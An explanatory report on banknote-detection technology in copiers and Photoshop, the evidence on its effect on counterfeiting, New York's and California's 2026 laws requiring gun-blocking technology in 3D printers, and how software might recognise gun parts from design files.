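Photoshop refused some people who had permission to copy banknotes. Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, had written authorisation from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, which he used in advertisements and on CD and DVD covers. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) reports that Photoshop CS would not open them. Adobe's support staff first told him that he should not be scanning banknotes for any reason. When he explained his work, they sent him to the Bank of England for special notes that Photoshop would accept, but the Bank had never heard of them. He could have gone back to Photoshop 7, but his firm would have lost the new version's other features.

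Adobe knew that the detector would stop people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal purposes, and Connor acknowledged this in the statement he drafted for the forum. He said that each country's central bank was responsible for providing images that people could use lawfully, and that the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing already had some that Photoshop would open. He suggested that customers complain to the central bank if it did not provide enough help.

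The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that wherever the technology restricts copying, the central bank or another authority will make banknote images available. Its website directs users to these images "for countries where they are available". Because the detector allows no exceptions, the banks give people who meet their conditions a different picture, presumably one without the signal. This works only if the bank has prepared a picture that suits the job. A designer who needs a crumpled £10 note in a particular light may still have to photograph one.

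The restriction probably affected fewer lawful users than the protests suggested. In the United States, a picture of a banknote had to be one-sided and differ substantially in size from a real note, and its maker had to destroy all copies, including computer files, after the last use. Princeton CITP noted that these rules were stricter than expected. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* also says that the program blocks "detailed images", which suggests that it will open a small, coarse picture. But a designer making a lawful enlargement needs a detailed scan, which Photoshop refuses to open.

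There was also at least one report of Photoshop refusing a picture, by Jon Sullivan, that Princeton CITP said nobody would mistake for currency. But readers who examined it said it contained the seal from a US banknote. If so, the software may have detected a real signal in a fragment of a real note, which would fit with Murdoch's failure to produce any false blocks. The documented complaints are mostly from people with a good reason to use a real banknote, and there is little evidence that the detector mistook other pictures for money. Nobody has published a count of either kind of case.

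### Attempts to make detection compulsory

The idea of requiring banknote detection by law dates from the time of the first copiers that had it. In 1993 the National Research Council recommended that the United States consider requiring it in all advanced colour copiers and printers, and noted that other countries were already considering doing so.

The European Union seems to have come closest to requiring banknote detection by law. In January 2004 CBS News reported that there was already a formal proposal to make all software companies include it. According to Princeton CITP, the European Central Bank was still considering whether to recommend legislation. Princeton CITP's account is probably more reliable, since it quotes the draft. The draft covered any product "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems". Princeton CITP objected that the internet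 itself fits this description. The draft also mentioned "the purposes of counterfeiting", but those words would not have narrowed it much, because any scanner that can copy a photograph can also copy a banknote.

In June 2004 *The Observer* reported in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* that manufacturers were "to be forced" to add detection under EU legislation due by the end of the year. The law firm Pinsent Masons repeated the story in *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes*, so the two articles are not independent evidence that a law was coming.

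The proposal appears to have lapsed. Three years later, the European Commission (2007) announced anti-counterfeiting measures that included a proposal to require banks and similar businesses to check euro notes before putting them back into circulation. In 2014, the European Parliament adopted a directive that dealt with criminal penalties, among other things. EUbusiness reported that it kept a maximum sentence of at least eight years for producing counterfeits and set one of at least five years for distributing them. In a November 2025 opinion on counterfeiting, the European Central Bank (2025) described the Counterfeit Deterrence System as something central banks support and use, and mentioned no duty on manufacturers. No public explanation of why the proposal disappeared has come to light, although the draft's scope and the industry's willingness to cooperate would both have been reasons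 to drop it.

No jurisdiction is known to have made banknote detection compulsory. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that a number of countries are considering legislation, import restrictions and "procurement preferences", which presumably means that governments would favour equipment with detection when they buy. It does not name the countries or say that any has acted.

Voluntary adoption could spread widely because a few large companies supplied much of the market, the code was free, and it rarely interfered with ordinary work once Adobe had rejected the early versions. Richard Wall, the Bank of Canada's representative in the group, said the industry had been very open to the problem. The possibility of a European law may also have encouraged companies to cooperate, though none has said so.

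### What the counterfeit figures show

Digital counterfeiting grew sharply after copiers began to refuse banknotes. The National Research Council reports that digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995, but 54% in 2005. Of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down, fewer than 20% used digital processes in 1995, compared with 93% in fiscal 2001.

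The National Research Council also gives the value of counterfeit dollars found in the United States in fiscal 2005, based on Secret Service data. Counterfeit notes were classed as "passed" if they had already been spent and "seized" if they had not.

| How counterfeiters made the notes | Passed ($ million) | Seized ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printing | 29.2 | 5.9 |
| Electrophotography (the process in colour copiers and laser printers) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
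| Offset press, in the US | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Offset press, abroad | 21.2 | 1.3 |
| Intaglio press, abroad | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Total | 56.2 | 14.7 |

Yet the total value of counterfeits passed in the United States had stayed roughly constant, at around $40 million to $50 million a year. If the total was $45 million in 1995, digital equipment accounted for less than half a million dollars of it and printing presses for nearly all the rest. By 2005, digital equipment accounted for about $31 million and presses for about $25 million. Digital counterfeits therefore seem to have largely replaced notes from presses, at least by value.

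These figures show that refusal by copiers did not stop counterfeiters from going digital, though digital counterfeiting might have grown even faster without it. The figures are also very weak evidence about the effect of the detector in image software. Photoshop users got it only in late 2003, after most of the rise had probably happened, and many people would still have had older software in 2005.

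The table does contain one hint that the copier blocks worked. Copiers and laser printers accounted for only 7% of the value of the digital counterfeits passed, and ink-jet printers for the other 93%. Opportunists may have switched from copiers that refused banknotes to scanners and ink-jet printers. But ink-jet printers were also cheap and common in homes, so the figures might have been much the same without the blocks.

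Comparing currencies gives another reason for caution. The National Research Council cites estimates of 5 counterfeits per million notes for the US dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. All four currencies' central banks belonged to the group that developed the detector. The dollar's average is low partly because many $1 bills are in circulation, but even the $100 bill had only about 30 counterfeits per million. Something other than membership must account for most of the difference. Detection could still explain some of it, since the banks do not disclose which notes carried the watermark at the time.

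Canada had the worst counterfeiting problem. Wall said in 2004 that personal computers and ink-jet printers produced nearly all of Canada's counterfeits. When counterfeit $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11% of merchants stopped accepting that denomination.

Later official statements are more reassuring but not very informative. According to a newspaper story circulated on the Politech mailing list, the Bank of England admitted in 2004 that counterfeits were increasing but would not say how many there were. The European Central Bank counted 353,000 counterfeit euro notes withdrawn from circulation in the second half of 2013, according to EU Reporter. In its opinion of November 2025, the bank repeated the European Commission's assessment that the yearly number of counterfeits "remains under control". It also passed on warnings about high-quality counterfeits sold on the darknet,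 notes with altered designs, and production centres in places such as Türkiye and China.

A recent counterfeiting total would not show what detection had achieved. Official counts are also incomplete, because some people throw away fake notes they receive or keep them as souvenirs. The Secret Service estimated that the counterfeit money in circulation was up to five times what it recovered in a year.

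### What the National Research Council concluded

The National Research Council published a first report on digital counterfeiting threats in 2006 and a fuller study in 2007. The 2006 committee called measures that stop a machine from producing counterfeits "technology blockers", and the 2007 committee called them "technology stoppers". Both believed these measures discouraged opportunists. The 2006 committee added that they would not deter determined counterfeiters, with more and more hacks available online. The 2007 committee wrote that blocks were "not a panacea" and that a badly designed one could seriously interfere with the equipment. Neither committee gave a measurement of how many counterfeits the blocks had prevented.

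The 2007 committee did explain where such a measurement would fit, using a simple model of how counterfeit money moves. Counterfeiters produce notes at a rate ρ, and police seize some of them at a rate *c* before anyone spends them. Counterfeiters try to spend the rest, and a fraction *s* of their attempts succeeds. Each note in circulation then changes hands at a rate θ, with a chance of 1 − *s* each time that the recipient rejects it and it drops out. Banks remove notes at a further rate β. If as much counterfeit money enters circulation as leaves it, the amount in circulation, *y*, is:

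y = s(ρ − c) / (β + θ(1 − s))

A block in a printer lowers ρ, while a banknote that shopkeepers can easily check lowers *s*. The committee compared two hypothetical security features. Feature A prevents 10% of production and 90% of attempts to spend a counterfeit, and feature B reverses those percentages. If police seize a fixed share of production, the formula's numerator is the same for both. With the committee's illustrative values of θ = 50 and β = 10, the denominator is 10 + 50 × 0.9 = 55 for feature A and 10 + 50 × 0.1 = 15 for feature B. Feature B therefore leaves more than three times as much counterfeit money in circulation, even though it prevents nine times as much production.

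This is because people can catch a recognisable counterfeit every time someone tries to spend it, whereas a printer can block it only once, when it is being printed. The committee warned against basing policy on the model until someone had measured its quantities. Even so, the example suggests that a very effective block could do less good than a banknote that people know how to check.

The National Research Council also doubted that anyone could protect a flat printed picture from copying for much longer. It expected that within five to ten years, casual counterfeiters would be able to reproduce one as skillfully as a computer graphics specialist. It therefore recommended features that a scanner cannot capture, such as images visible only when light shines through the note.

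### Other explanations, and how to test them

Suppose that counterfeiting of some currency fell after its central bank adopted detection. There would be at least four other possible explanations.

Better banknotes and training could also explain a fall in counterfeiting. The United States redesigned most of its notes from 1990 onwards, and controlled studies found that people spotted counterfeits of the new designs more easily. According to the National Research Council, educating cash handlers in Canada dramatically reduced the number of counterfeits they accepted.

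The Secret Service also shut down large counterfeiting operations, particularly in Colombia, where its work was unrelated to Photoshop or office copiers. As it did so, the value of counterfeit dollars seized abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005.

People may also use less cash, which gives counterfeiters fewer chances to spend their notes. A rate per million notes does not fully correct for this, because notes held as savings count towards the total in circulation even though nobody is spending or checking them. When the National Research Council reported, the value of US currency in circulation was growing by about 6.5% a year, but much of it was abroad, where people often hold dollars as savings.

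Finally, counterfeiters may change their methods. Someone who cannot copy a note at home might find unprotected software, copy a note without the signal, or buy finished counterfeits on the darknet. Detection would then reduce the number of counterfeits made on ordinary printers more than it reduced the total number in circulation.

Researchers could estimate the effect of detection by comparing counterfeiting of banknotes with and without the signal, before and after detectors became common. Better policing or less use of cash should affect both kinds of note similarly. They could also compare ink-jet and press counterfeits of the same note. A better banknote design makes both harder to spend, but only the ink-jet counterfeits would normally go through a protected scanner, program or printer. Better still, they could identify the model of printer or copier used for each counterfeit and compare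 models sold in the same year with and without detection.

If counterfeiters switch from notes with the signal to notes without it, even a careful comparison of marked and unmarked notes is misleading. Suppose people make 1,000 ink-jet counterfeits a year of a marked note and 1,000 of an unmarked one, and better policing alone would reduce each number to 700. Detection prevents another 200 counterfeits of the marked note, but counterfeiters make 100 more of the unmarked note instead. The counts are now 500 and 800. A researcher who assumed that both counts would have been equal without detection would expect 800 counterfeits of the marked note, find 500, and credit detection with preventing 300. Detection actually reduced the total by only 100, from 1,400 to 1,300.

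No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons. Outsiders would struggle to make them because the central banks do not disclose which notes carry the watermark or which products contain the detector. The banks presumably have this information, and the Secret Service classifies every counterfeit it receives by likely source, so the United States may already have much of the necessary data.

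The 1993 committee noted that a government can measure how well a feature helps people detect counterfeits, but can hardly prove that the feature is the reason counterfeits have *not* appeared. It is reasonable to think that detection stops some people who would otherwise copy a note on impulse, since the machine refuses just when they are tempted. It is not known how many such people there are, or how many of them use another method instead.

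### Tracking dots

Some advanced copiers printed dots encoding their serial number on every page. When someone copied a few bills at the office, the dots could identify the machine. These cases were the hardest to investigate because they left almost no other leads.

In 1993 the National Research Council thought that the dots would probably deter some copying as well as making counterfeits traceable. It suggested extending them to colour printers, including ink-jet models, but warned that this might require more computing power and said someone should examine the cost. It acknowledged in a footnote that tracing raised other public policy questions, but considered only the value of tracing against counterfeiting. Its description of the system gives no example of a counterfeiter caught by tracing the dots.

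The dots do not seem to have solved the problem of tracing ink-jet counterfeits. In 2007 the National Research Council still wrote that these "may be almost impossible to track", because people printed them in widely scattered places and at irregular times. Either most ink-jet printers did not print such dots, or the dots did not help investigators much.

Tracking dots also make it harder to judge how much refusal reduced counterfeiting. Some people may have stopped counterfeiting money on colour copiers because the copier refused, and others because they feared that the police could trace the copy. Separating the two effects would require copiers with only one of these features, and records of which machines counterfeiters had used.

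## What do the New York and California laws require of 3D printers?

New York and California have passed laws against selling 3D printers without blocking technology, the legal term for whatever stops a printer from running a job until software has checked it for gun parts. Neither sales ban applies yet. New York's probably won't apply before 2029, and an expert group can delay it indefinitely by finding that the technology isn't feasible. California's depends on ASTM International publishing a standard that nobody is known to be writing.

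New York and California have started with a legal duty and left others to decide what the detector must do, whereas the central banks offered manufacturers a detector.

### What New York's law covers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*. The definitions are in section 837-aa of the Executive Law, which the New York State Senate publishes online as *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026).

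A "three-dimensional printer" is any machine that can make an object from a digital design file by adding material, or make three-dimensional changes to an object by cutting material away. The second half of the definition includes computer-controlled mills, lathes and routers. The definition sets no limit on price, size or material, so read literally, it covers a cheap desktop printer, a machine that prints concrete walls and the mill that a dental laboratory uses to cut crowns. The rest of the section does not fit cutting machines well, since it refers to stopping a "print job".

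Blocking technology means hardware, software, firmware or other built-in measures "capable of ensuring" that the printer will not start a job until a detection algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. A printer that relied on a remote server for this check would therefore be unable to start any job while its internet connection was down.

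The definition does not require the algorithm to be right. If the algorithm wrongly clears a gun part and the printer makes the part, the printer still seems to meet the definition, because the algorithm evaluated the file. The statute leaves the acceptable number of misses to performance standards that the state has yet to write, and it does not mention harmless files blocked by mistake.

The detection algorithm is a "software service" that checks whether someone could use a file to print a firearm or an illegal part. It must handle STL files, other design files or "geometric code", which presumably means toolpaths in G-code. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the body of a gun, which holds the firing mechanism), any "major component of a firearm", and any part "designed and intended" to convert a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Software can't easily apply that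 last test, because a design file doesn't record what its designer intended.

The same budget act, the New York State Senate's *S. 9005--C* (2026), created crimes concerning gun files. These cover more items than the printer section does, including rifles, shotguns and silencers. It is now a misdemeanor to knowingly sell or give such a file to someone who lacks either a state gunsmith licence or a federal firearms licence, unless the sender reasonably believes that the recipient will not use it illegally or both of them are outside New York. Possessing a file with intent to make an illegal weapon is also a misdemeanor. These crimes took effect 90 days after the signing and apply whether or not blocking technology ever works.

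### The library and the working group

The law allows the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services to keep a library of design files for guns and illegal parts, including scans of guns police have seized. The division may ask another agency or a university to run it. Printer manufacturers, software vendors and certain experts would have access to develop detectors, and the division must prohibit them from publishing the contents.

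The law permits this library but does not require it. Unlike the banknote detectors, the library would need constant additions, because someone would have to find and add each new gun design. The statute therefore provides for updates.

A working group must recommend suitable types of blocking technology, minimum performance standards and safeguards against circumvention, and the division then turns its recommendations into rules. The division, the Department of State and the State University of New York choose the group's members, who must include experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety.

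If the group determines that it is "not technologically feasible" to require blocking technology in printers sold in New York, it must report this, and the division need not issue any rules unless the group reverses that finding. The law does not require the group to reconsider. It also does not define "feasible", so the group could decide either way about a detector that caught every published gun file but missed altered copies.

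The three agencies had to convene the group by 25 August 2026. No meeting announcement or member list has been found, so it is unclear whether they did.

### The sales ban

Once it takes effect, section 396-eeee of the General Business Law, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), will prohibit anyone from selling or delivering a printer in New York unless it has blocking technology. The ban covers manufacturers, online shops and people selling a used printer to a neighbour. EFF objected to the liability for second-hand sellers when it appeared in an April draft. It also warned that people in remote areas would have to drive to one of the few shops that sold printers, which suggests that the draft restricted online sales. The enacted text contains no such restriction.

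Owners can keep using the printers they have. Neither section makes it illegal to disable the blocking technology after buying a printer, although making a gun without a serial number by any method is a felony in New York.

The only exemption is for a buyer who holds both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, and there is none for schools, hospitals or factories. To use the exemption, the buyer must write to the attorney general, who checks the licences and authorises the purchase.

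The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and order restitution, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A "gun industry member" also faces a civil penalty of $5,000 for each "qualified product" sold unlawfully, but this probably does not apply to an ordinary printer shop. The budget act defines a gun industry member as a business dealing in firearms, ammunition, accessories, gun parts or gun files, and a qualified product as a firearm, ammunition, a component part or a gun file. Neither definition mentions printers. A gun dealer who also sold printers would be a gun industry member, but a court would still have to decide whether a printer can be a qualified product.

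### When New York's ban could begin

The ban starts one year after the division issues its rules. If everyone involved takes as long as the law allows, the timetable is:

1. The law takes effect on 27 May 2026, and the agencies convene the working group within 90 days, by 25 August 2026.
2. The group makes its recommendations within a year, by 25 August 2027.
3. The division issues rules within nine months, by 25 May 2028.
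4. The sales ban begins a year later, on 25 May 2029.

This is why Lieb gives 2029 as the starting date. The ban could begin earlier, because the first three periods are upper limits and only the final one-year period is fixed. If the division had issued rules at the start of December 2026, the ban would have begun in December 2027. Delay is much more likely. A late first meeting would push back every later date, and a finding that the technology is not feasible would leave the ban with no starting date.

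### California's condition

California's law, AB 2047, became Chapter 461 of the state's statutes on 26 September 2026. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), defines blocking technology in nearly the same way as New York's law, but printers must refuse only firearms and devices for converting a weapon into a machine gun, a shorter list than New York's. The definition of "firearm" comes from two subsections of the Penal Code, the second of which extends the term to frames and receivers.

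The definition of a printer comes from a 2023 California law on gun files (LegiScan, *CA AB1089*, 2023). The definition apparently leaves out cutting machines, since Masuch, in *Update on the fight against ghost guns* (2026), says similar restrictions might extend to computer-controlled milling in future.

The California Department of Justice must start checking by 1 July 2027, and then every quarter, whether ASTM has published a standard for equipping 3D printers with blocking technology. If a published standard does "demonstrate that it is technologically feasible" to equip printers this way, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations with minimum performance standards. The sales ban then begins a year after that.

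If the department finds a suitable standard on 1 July 2027 and takes the full 24 months to publish its guidance, the guidance would come out on 1 July 2029 and the ban would begin on 1 July 2030. If it found the standard just before July 2029, the ban might not begin until the middle of 2032. In either case, the ban would begin earlier if the department finished the guidance sooner.

The department can stop checking if ASTM has published no such standard by 1 July 2029. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) takes this to mean that the law would never activate. That is the likely result, but the clause only ends the department's duty to keep checking. It doesn't repeal the law or forbid the department from checking again. Read literally, the clause also applies only if there is no published standard. If ASTM published one that failed to show feasibility, the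 ban would not start, but the department would have to keep checking every quarter.

The two states effectively put the burden of proof on opposite sides. New York's process continues unless the experts find that blocking is infeasible, while California's does not proceed until a standard shows that it is feasible. California's department may borrow from another state's standards when it writes its guidance, so New York's rules could shape California's, but they could not replace the ASTM standard that California's process requires.

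The California ban covers selling a printer, offering one for sale and transferring one in return for something. Owners can keep their existing printers, which *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports are exempt, but the statute has no exemption for reselling them. The only exemption is for printers "used exclusively" to make props in the entertainment industry, and a shop may find it hard to know what a buyer will make. The department can add exemptions if they are consistent with the law's purpose.

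AB 2047 also protects people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology, or to maintain a library for that purpose. California allows civil suits against people who distribute such files, so without this protection a company building a detector might be sued for collecting the files it needs.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers, apparently not cutting machines |
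| What they must refuse | Firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, machine-gun conversion parts | Firearms and machine-gun conversion devices |
| What must happen first | Working group recommends standards, then the state issues rules | ASTM standard shows feasibility, then the state issues guidance |
| Start of sales ban | One year after the rules; 25 May 2029 if each step takes the full time | One year after the guidance; 1 July 2030 if the state finds a standard on 1 July 2027 and takes the full 24 months |
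| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for props; the state may add others |
| Penalty | $5,000 for gun businesses, probably not for printer shops | None specified |

### How AB 2047 changed

The bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2026 was much stricter. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as the Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund and two related groups, Moms Demand Action and Students Demand Action. The state would have written performance standards by July 2027 and begun certifying detection algorithms by January 2028. Manufacturers would then have had to declare that each model contained a certified algorithm. From 1 March 2029, shops could have sold only models on a state list. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking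 technology with intent to make guns.

LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) gives the dates of five rounds of amendments. The first, on 18 May, removed state certification and left manufacturers to vouch for their own printers. The 15 June amendments moved the start of the ban to 1 December 2029. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the 15 June version, which still included the state list. The 2 July amendments removed the crime of circumvention.

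The July text was the most detailed description from either state of how a gun-blocking printer should work. It described two designs. In one, the printer's firmware contains the algorithm and checks every toolpath it receives. In the other, the algorithm is in the slicer, and the printer accepts toolpaths only from that slicer. The second design is close to the one EFF expects manufacturers to choose. Whoever wrote the standards would also have had to consider other designs, including ones compatible with open-source software, if a "technically skilled user" would find them at least as hard to defeat.

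The July version would also have required the state to set acceptable rates of false blocks and misses, and barred it from demanding that an algorithm catch every gun file. The algorithm would have had to be able to detect at least the files commonly shared on internet forums and modified versions of them. A seller could have faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

On 17 August, amendments replaced nearly all of this with the wait for ASTM. They removed the list of printers, the error rates, the two designs and the penalty. They also removed exemptions for licensed gun manufacturers, law enforcement, various engineering industries and private resale of older printers. The bill therefore became weaker but covered more machines. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) still described it as a requirement for "consumer 3D printers", but the enacted text is not limited to consumer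 machines.

Amendments on 28 August added the exemption for props and the requirement that the ASTM standard show feasibility. Both houses passed the bill three days later, the Assembly by 60 votes to 18. The final law makes it "unlawful" to sell a printer without blocking technology but sets no penalty of its own. The state would presumably have to enforce the ban through its general laws against unlawful business practices.

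To explain the August changes, Fabbaloo suggests that senators who doubted the technology could work did not want to vote against a gun-safety bill, so they passed it and left ASTM to decide its fate. This is speculation, though the law would allow that outcome. After it passed, Stevenson (2026) wrote in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that the result seemed to satisfy all parties.

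### Will ASTM write a standard?

In August Fabbaloo reported that ASTM had nothing on blocking guns, and in October Morales said the standard was still unwritten. No ASTM project to write one has become public since. According to Masuch, the California authorities have no plans to commission one. The law requires the department to look for a standard but does not require anyone to produce it.

Standards like this usually come from committees that include the industry concerned, so printer manufacturers could help decide whether they ever have to comply with California's law. Masuch thinks they face a difficult choice, since they don't want requirements that hinder legitimate industrial work but also don't want to appear to obstruct efforts against illegal guns. The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation in both states, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's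 not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement.

### Other states

Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* describes a similar proposal in Washington to ban the sale of printers without blocking software. At the end of June 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) still referred to the measure as introduced legislation, and there is no sign that it has passed. No printer mandate seems to have become law in Colorado or any other state either. Everytown counts eleven states that generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them.

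The prosecutors took an approach closer to the central banks'. In their letter, they urged companies to adopt blocking technology without waiting for a law to require it, and asked to meet with them. If large manufacturers agreed, or decided to build one version of each printer for the whole country, the technology could reach states with no such law. Lieb notes that New York and California are populous enough for their requirements to set industry standards.

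### Free speech

*Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) calls New York's requirement a mandate for "surveillance and censorship". Mir, who works for EFF, also told Lieb that print-blocking algorithms block a lot of lawful speech. The argument is that a three-dimensional design can be expression, as a sculpture is, and that a printer will sometimes refuse a lawful one. David Tobin, a producer at the video channel 3D Printing Nerd and a leading opponent of AB 2047, gave Masuch the example of someone who prints many parts that look "bad" and builds a giant flower from them for an art installation.

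Opponents could also object that both laws require a design to pass a check before its owner can print it. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get approval before they speak.

A state could reply that it is regulating what a machine makes, not what anyone publishes. The owner of a blocked design can still show it on a screen, and the printer rules don't prevent them from sending it to someone else. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs, offers some support for this distinction. The federal appeals court that covers New York held that computer code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it communicates. The government must still avoid burdening substantially more speech than it needs to. A printer's rate of false blocks could therefore matter in court, since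 a blocking system that refused many harmless sculptures would be harder to defend.

The speech objection is probably stronger against New York's new crimes, which directly restrict who may share a file. The exception for a sender who reasonably believes the recipient won't misuse the file may help the state defend them, though people who post files publicly don't know who will download them.

### The right to bear arms

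The National Rifle Association (NRA) objects that the laws restrict people who want to make guns lawfully. John Commerford, who heads its lobbying arm, told Lieb that home-made firearms are an American tradition dating back to the founding of the republic. The claim matters legally because, under *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), a government that restricts conduct covered by the Second Amendment must show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the right to keep and bear arms includes a right to make them.

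Everytown supports the laws, arguing that 3D printers let children, people with felony convictions, and others who cannot legally buy guns obtain them. A printer that blocks the production of such guns would also make existing state prohibitions harder to violate. A state could add that neither law stops anyone from buying or owning a gun.

New York exempts licensed gunsmiths, so at least some people who may lawfully make guns can still buy an unrestricted printer, which helps the state answer the NRA. In August, California dropped its exemption for companies that the state has licensed to make firearms, so the ban would apply to printers for them too unless the department restores the exemption by regulation.

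It is unclear whether anyone has sued over either law. Neither Lieb, who reported on the constitutional objections in June, nor Masuch, writing in September, mentions a lawsuit. The sales bans would be hard to challenge now because federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury, and the bans are years away and may never take effect. New York's criminal provisions on gun files already apply, so a challenge to them would not face this obstacle.

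## How could a printer tell a gun part from a harmless object?

Software can recognise a known gun part even after someone has rotated it, roughened its surface or rebuilt its file, but no published method can work out whether an unfamiliar object would function as a gun part. A gun-blocking printer's success would therefore depend largely on how many people print known designs.

Researchers and companies have proposed four methods. File matching checks whether a file is an exact copy of a forbidden one, and geometric search checks whether its shape is similar. A trained classifier uses whatever features distinguished guns from other objects in its training examples. Toolpath analysis reconstructs the object from the printer's instructions and then tries to identify it.

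### Matching the file

A printer's firmware, a slicer or a server could compute the hash of a design file or toolpath and look it up in a table of forbidden hashes, because this takes very little computing. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, which compared several kinds of detector, timed hashing at about 1 millisecond per file on a laptop. Hashing also blocks almost no harmless jobs, because two different files practically never have the same hash.

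As Weinberg pointed out, any change to a file changes its hash. This is a serious weakness because an enormous number of different files can describe the same object. An STL file lists the triangles that make up the object's surface, in any order. Even a plain cube needs 12 triangles, which a program could write in 479,001,600 different orders. Each order gives a different hash, although the printed cube is the same. Some programs rewrite a file when a user opens and saves it, so people could get past a file matcher without meaning to.

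### Searching by shape

Geometric search reads the whole 3D model and reduces it to a signature, a list of numbers that describes the shape regardless of how the file stores it. The program compares this signature with a library of signatures of known gun parts and refuses the job if any is close enough. This could happen in the slicer, or in a cloud service when a user uploads a file.

One signature describes how the object's surface would vibrate if someone struck it. On a square drum, for example, the second-lowest tone has about 1.58 times the frequency of the lowest. On a rectangular drum twice as long as it is wide, the ratio is about 1.26. A larger drum of the same shape has lower tones but the same ratios between them. A program can calculate similar tones for the surface of any 3D model and compare the pattern with those in the library. Turning the object leaves the tones unchanged,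 and covering the same surface with a different set of triangles barely affects them.

Researchers at Columbia University tested a signature of this kind, called the Laplace–Beltrami spectrum. Their program analyzes each connected piece of a model separately, so it can find a known part even when the file contains other objects.

### The D2 histogram

A simpler signature, the D2 shape distribution, is a histogram of the distances between random pairs of points on an object's surface. Pham, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing*, one of the earliest experiments on recognising weapons before a printer makes them. They took the idea from a 2002 paper by Osada and colleagues, who wanted to search collections of 3D models for ordinary things such as chairs and cars.

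A program calculates the histogram in four steps:

1. It picks two random points on the surface and measures the straight-line distance between them.
2. It repeats this many times. The points should be spread evenly over the surface, because otherwise an area with many small triangles would count for too much.
3. It divides the range from the shortest distance to the longest into equal bins and counts the distances in each bin.
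4. It divides each count by the total number of distances, so that the values add up to 1.

Suppose a printer has to refuse mugs. The table compares the mug in its library with three print jobs, using five bins. The ruler's values are those of a very thin rod, and the other values are invented.

| Object | Bin 1 (shortest) | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 (longest) | Difference from library mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
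| Library mug | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mug with a thicker handle | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Plant pot | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Ruler | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The last column compares the histograms bin by bin and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

D(p, q) = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p₅ − q₅|

For the mug with the thicker handle, the difference is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. The difference can range from 0 for identical histograms to 2 for histograms that share no occupied bins.

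If the printer refuses anything with a difference below 0.20, it blocks the altered mug and prints the ruler, but it also blocks the plant pot, which is a false block. Lowering the limit to 0.10 would allow the pot and still block this mug, but the printer might then miss a mug with a bigger change.

The histogram stays the same when somebody turns or moves the object, because the distances don't change. Enlarging the object multiplies every distance by the same factor. The bins run from the shortest distance to the longest, so they stretch by that factor too, and each keeps the same count. This makes the method hard to evade by changing the scale, but a real mug and a doll's-house mug also have the same histogram, so the printer would have to check the size separately.

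Different shapes can also have the same distances. Marks on a ruler at 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 cm have the same 15 distances between them as marks at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17 cm. Exact coincidences like this are presumably rare among real objects, so near matches like the mug and the plant pot are more likely to cause false blocks.

### Trained classifiers

Geometric search can find a design only if the library contains something similar. Pham and colleagues gave this as a reason to train a neural network instead. People label a large number of 3D models as weapons or harmless objects, and training adjusts the network until its answers mostly match the labels. The network can then score a model that isn't in any library, and may recognise it as a weapon if it resembles the training examples closely enough.

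Pham and colleagues measured 1,048,576 distances on each model and sorted them into 1,024 bins. An average bin held 1,024 distances, so random sampling would change its count by about 3% from one run to the next. They fed the 1,024 values into a small network with two outputs. The network ran on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor, so a slicer could probably run it too.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of models. With 100 models, the network got 30% of its test answers right, which is worse than guessing between two outputs. With 1,000 it got 80.5% right, and with 4,000 it got 99.72%. The paper's headline accuracy of 98.03% is lower because it averages the test and training results.

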